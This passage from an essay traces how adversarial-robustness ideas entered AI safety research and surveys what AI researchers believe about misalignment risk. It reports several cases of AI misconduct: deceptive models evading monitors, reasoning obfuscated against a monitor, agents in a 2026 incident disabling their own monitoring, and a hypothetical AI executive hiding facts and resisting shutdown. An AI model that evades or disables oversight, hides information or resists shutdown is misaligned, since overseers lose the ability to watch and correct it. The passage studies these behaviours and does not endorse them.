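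In defence of image research, Hendrycks and his co-author argued that attacks on images are much stronger than attacks on text, because an attacker can follow the gradient. Images therefore give researchers practice against a powerful optimiser. They added that people will use automated monitors to watch for destructive behaviour, and that those monitors must withstand adversaries. This second argument is better, because a deceptive model trying to pass a monitor must, like an attacker, produce something the monitor misjudges. Robustness research can't reveal whether a model intends to deceive, but it is relevant to whether the deception works. The 2021 agenda had already placed deception mainly under monitoring and honesty.

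Another objection was that people can correct a helper during training, so a more robust helper would only reduce the number of corrections. Defenders replied that the reduction could be enormous, because people might need to make only a few corrections that generalise instead of correcting most errors one by one. The Go experiments support the defenders, since the program was still vulnerable to new attacks after repeated rounds of attack and repair.

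A different worry was that if a misaligned system escaped control, people might want to exploit its weaknesses, and a robust system would have fewer. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* partly avoids this problem because it focuses mainly on the helper models.

Critics also said that adversarial training mostly advances capabilities, and that companies would do it anyway because removing mistakes that researchers can already predict makes a better product. For image models, the evidence is against them. The fifth essay points out that almost no robustness method improves ordinary accuracy and that adversarial training lowers it dramatically. FAR AI gives the example of one of the best certified defences of 2022, which classified 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, a score that ordinary models had reached four years earlier. The criticism is stronger for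 language models, since the fifth essay concedes that adversarial examples written by people seem to make them more capable in general.

In "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test for such disputes, in which researchers report how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general ability, for instance on ImageNet. Anomaly detectors tend to improve as classifiers become more accurate, so a new detector counts as progress in safety only if it does better than the gain in accuracy would predict. They applied the same test to alignment research, arguing that training a language model on what users prefer tends to make it more capable because users prefer smarter models. They also rejected the argument that safety researchers must build stronger models to study them, since many neglected problems did not require it and others were already building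 such models.

The test guards against one kind of mistake, but a method would still get full marks for resisting changes that no attacker or optimiser would make. Gilmer and colleagues made this complaint in 2018.

### What laboratories and funders took up

Hendrycks's doctoral work had funders from both sides of the field, the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later funded the trojan contest's prizes. Hendrycks still used the same four areas in a later talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*.

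Laboratories have taken up monitoring and robustness most visibly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 recent outputs from OpenAI, including papers on monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, training against scheming, and using extra computation at answer time to resist attacks. Wojciech Zaremba, first author of the paper on resisting attacks, had helped discover adversarial examples in images in 2013. The monitoring paper's title includes a warning about "promoting obfuscation", which is proxy gaming with a monitor as the proxy.

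The vocabulary has also spread. Schwinn and colleagues define "adversarial alignment" as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone manipulates its inputs. They cite Hendrycks and Mazeika on why the stakes are higher than they were for image classifiers. Carlini had co-written the agenda that brought adversarial machine learning and alignment together, but in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* he introduced himself as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room.

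OpenAI's incidents of October 2026 fit the agenda's fourth area better than its first. The agents disabled their monitoring instead of fooling it with a carefully chosen input. A more robust monitor would not have helped, because the weakness was in the permissions and software around it.

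## What researchers said when asked: surveys and interviews, 2016 to 2022

Hendrycks had avoided the term "AGI" in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" to keep from putting academics off. A few months later, in February and March 2022, Vael Gates raised the subject directly with 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML in 2021, and the other five were outside recommendations.

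In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented researchers with two arguments and asked what they thought. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anybody or running out of money. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people switching them off or limiting them. The AI executive might, for instance, leave awkward facts out of a one-page memo so that people approve its plan.

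These arguments describe a misaligned model and an optimiser that exploits a flawed objective. Gates did not ask about outside attackers, or whether AI safety should be treated like computer security, so the answers are only indirect evidence about the adversarial framing.

Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, that objectives would be flawed, 55 said at some point that it was valid. So did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second, that machines would resist shutdown. The group therefore accepted the two arguments at similar rates, whereas LeCun had accepted only the one about objectives. Many individuals also accepted just one. Among academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both.

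The 58% who accepted the first argument include everyone who called it valid at some point. Fifty-eight people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 gave both verdicts. Counting only those who never called it invalid lowers the share to at most 39%. The same change lowers support for the second argument from 60% to at most 44%.

Some of this wavering probably came from unfamiliarity. Although 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and 30 of the 55 who accepted the first argument had not heard of alignment. In a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that most interviewees had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

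### What the objections reject

Common objections to the first argument were that normal AI development would solve the problem, that humans have alignment problems too, that testing would catch faults before release, that designers would not write such an objective, and that alignment does not have to be perfect.

Two of these are rejections of worst-case reasoning. People who say that alignment need not be perfect reject the standard itself and accept that a system may sometimes fail. Relying on testing means assuming that the tests will include the situations that matter, which is reasonable for common faults but not for something like a backdoor.

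The claim about objectives is different because, if it is true, there will be no flaw to exploit. Someone could make this claim and still think that worst cases matter. It was also one of the two most common replies to the second argument, along with the claim that people or other AI systems would provide oversight, and LeCun had made both in 2019. The comparison with humans implies a limit on how bad the worst case could be. The claim about normal development is the hardest to classify because the label covered a wide mix of answers. Some of these people may have expected researchers to adopt stricter methods when they needed them.

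Another 17 people said they worried more about misuse of AI than about misalignment. Like the security specialists who compiled the Threat Matrix, they thought of the adversary as a person.

Gates asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Some who declined wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, which supports Hendrycks's belief that concrete problems would recruit more researchers than philosophical arguments. But Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so researchers in general were probably less interested than this group.

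Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had taken some new action at work. None of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research reported a new action.

### Differences between fields

Acceptance of the first argument varied widely by field. It was 82% among people whose websites or Google Scholar profiles placed them in near-term safety and related areas, 70% in reinforcement learning and 65% in deep learning, but 43% in computer vision and 42% in language research. The safety group included people who worked on adversarial learning, security, robustness and privacy. Researchers who study attackers may find it easier to imagine an AI system going wrong.

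The data can't support that conclusion. The safety group also included people working on fairness, interpretability and long-term safety, some of whom had presumably accepted the argument before Gates spoke to them. The percentages come from only 14 of 17 people in safety and 5 of 12 in language research, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 59% to 94% for safety and 19% to 68% for language research.

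The interview method also makes the difference between fields less certain. Gates led each conversation, argued for one side, and skipped questions when a participant seemed uninterested. One other person did most of the sorting of answers into categories and could see who had said what, and Gates did not check every label. Even if the difference is real, the field may not have produced the belief, because people who already worry about failure may choose to study security.

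Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who carried out the analysis, looked for links between the researchers' backgrounds and their answers. Using the fields that people had named in the interviews, they computed more than 360 correlations. Of these, 17 were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone should produce about 18. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates called the analyses by field "chaotic" and said that they should not be trusted.

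### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys reached many more people than interviews did, but gave less chance to find out what they meant. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and again in 2022, with nearly the same questions. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) published the 2016 results, and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) compares the two surveys.

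| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% |
| Society should give safety research more or much more priority | 49% | 69% |
| Russell's argument points to a problem that is more than moderately important | 39% | 58% |
| Work on that problem today is more valuable than work on other AI problems | 8% | 27% |
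| That problem is harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% |

The median did not change, but respondents disagreed widely. In 2022, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance.

The questions about Russell's argument come closest to the adversarial framing. Respondents read a passage in which he argues that a system optimising only some of the variables people care about will often push the others to extreme values, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Far more researchers took this seriously in 2022 than in 2016. Most still did not think working on it was more valuable than other AI research, which fits the complaint that there was nothing yet to study. Because the passage makes two claims, a respondent who believed only the one about neglected variables could also have called the problem important.

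Support for safety research is even harder to interpret. The 2022 questionnaire defined such research as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included formal verification, interpretability, public policy and long-term existential risk. A respondent who wanted more policy research but found the idea of AI causing extinction absurd could have chosen "much more".

Answers also varied with small changes in wording. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%, although the second event is a special case of the first. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or that the more specific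 story seemed more believable.

Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. If a share *r* of the people contacted reply, and a share *s* of those give some answer, the share *p* of the whole group who would give it must satisfy

$$rs\;\le\;p\;\le\;rs+(1-r)$$

This gives a range of 8% to 91% for the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which was 48% among those who replied. The extremes are implausible, but the width of the range shows how much the 48% figure depends on the people who replied being like those who did not.

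There is some evidence that the respondents were representative of the people invited. The 2016 invitation did not mention the survey's topic, and AI Impacts introduced the 2022 questionnaire as a study of progress in AI without mentioning danger, which should have limited the tendency of worried people to reply more often. Grace and colleagues also compared 406 respondents from 2016 with 399 people who did not reply, and found little difference in region or seniority, though the respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 against 4,528). Nobody could compare the two groups' opinions about risk.

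### Language researchers

The third survey of 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked people who study natural language processing (NLP), among other questions, whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%).

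The share of respondents who find an outcome plausible can't be compared directly with a median probability, because someone who puts the chance at 2% might agree with the statement or reject it. The statement also set a high bar, and some respondents said they would have agreed with a milder one. Others objected to the word "decisions" because they thought everything an AI system does can be traced to choices people made about its data, design and use. This objection rejects a central assumption of the adversarial framing, that the system is an agent.

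A larger group, 58%, agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for language researchers. Academics made up 73% of these respondents, so Hendrycks may have underestimated their interest in AGI. He may still have been right about what they would work on, because agreeing that a subject deserves attention is much easier than changing one's own research.

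Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict one another's answers. Respondents greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in benchmarks, which suggests that some researchers who worked within the benchmark culture privately doubted it.

This sample was the least representative of the three. The 327 respondents who met the survey's definition of an active researcher were about 5% of those eligible. They had most often heard of the survey through Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association.

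### Later surveys

The median probability that researchers give to a very bad outcome has stayed low. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median of 2% from a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who had reworded the question. After ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 respondents nearly the same questions as before. The median, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was again about 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 the *FAQ* on its methods listed the results as "coming soon".

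For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into statements and put them to AI experts. The 111 who responded were about 10% of those contacted.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
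| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, and a researcher who holds both accepts safety as part of the job without accepting the worst case as the standard.

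Field thought some of the scepticism came from unfamiliarity. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that AI systems can always be turned off, compared with 41% of the others. But about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field had attended. Because they knew the terms and were already worried, including them would by itself produce part of this pattern. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

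Field tested the explanation more directly by giving each participant one of four short passages to read, including a warning by Russell and a news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject and only 87 people got past this stage.
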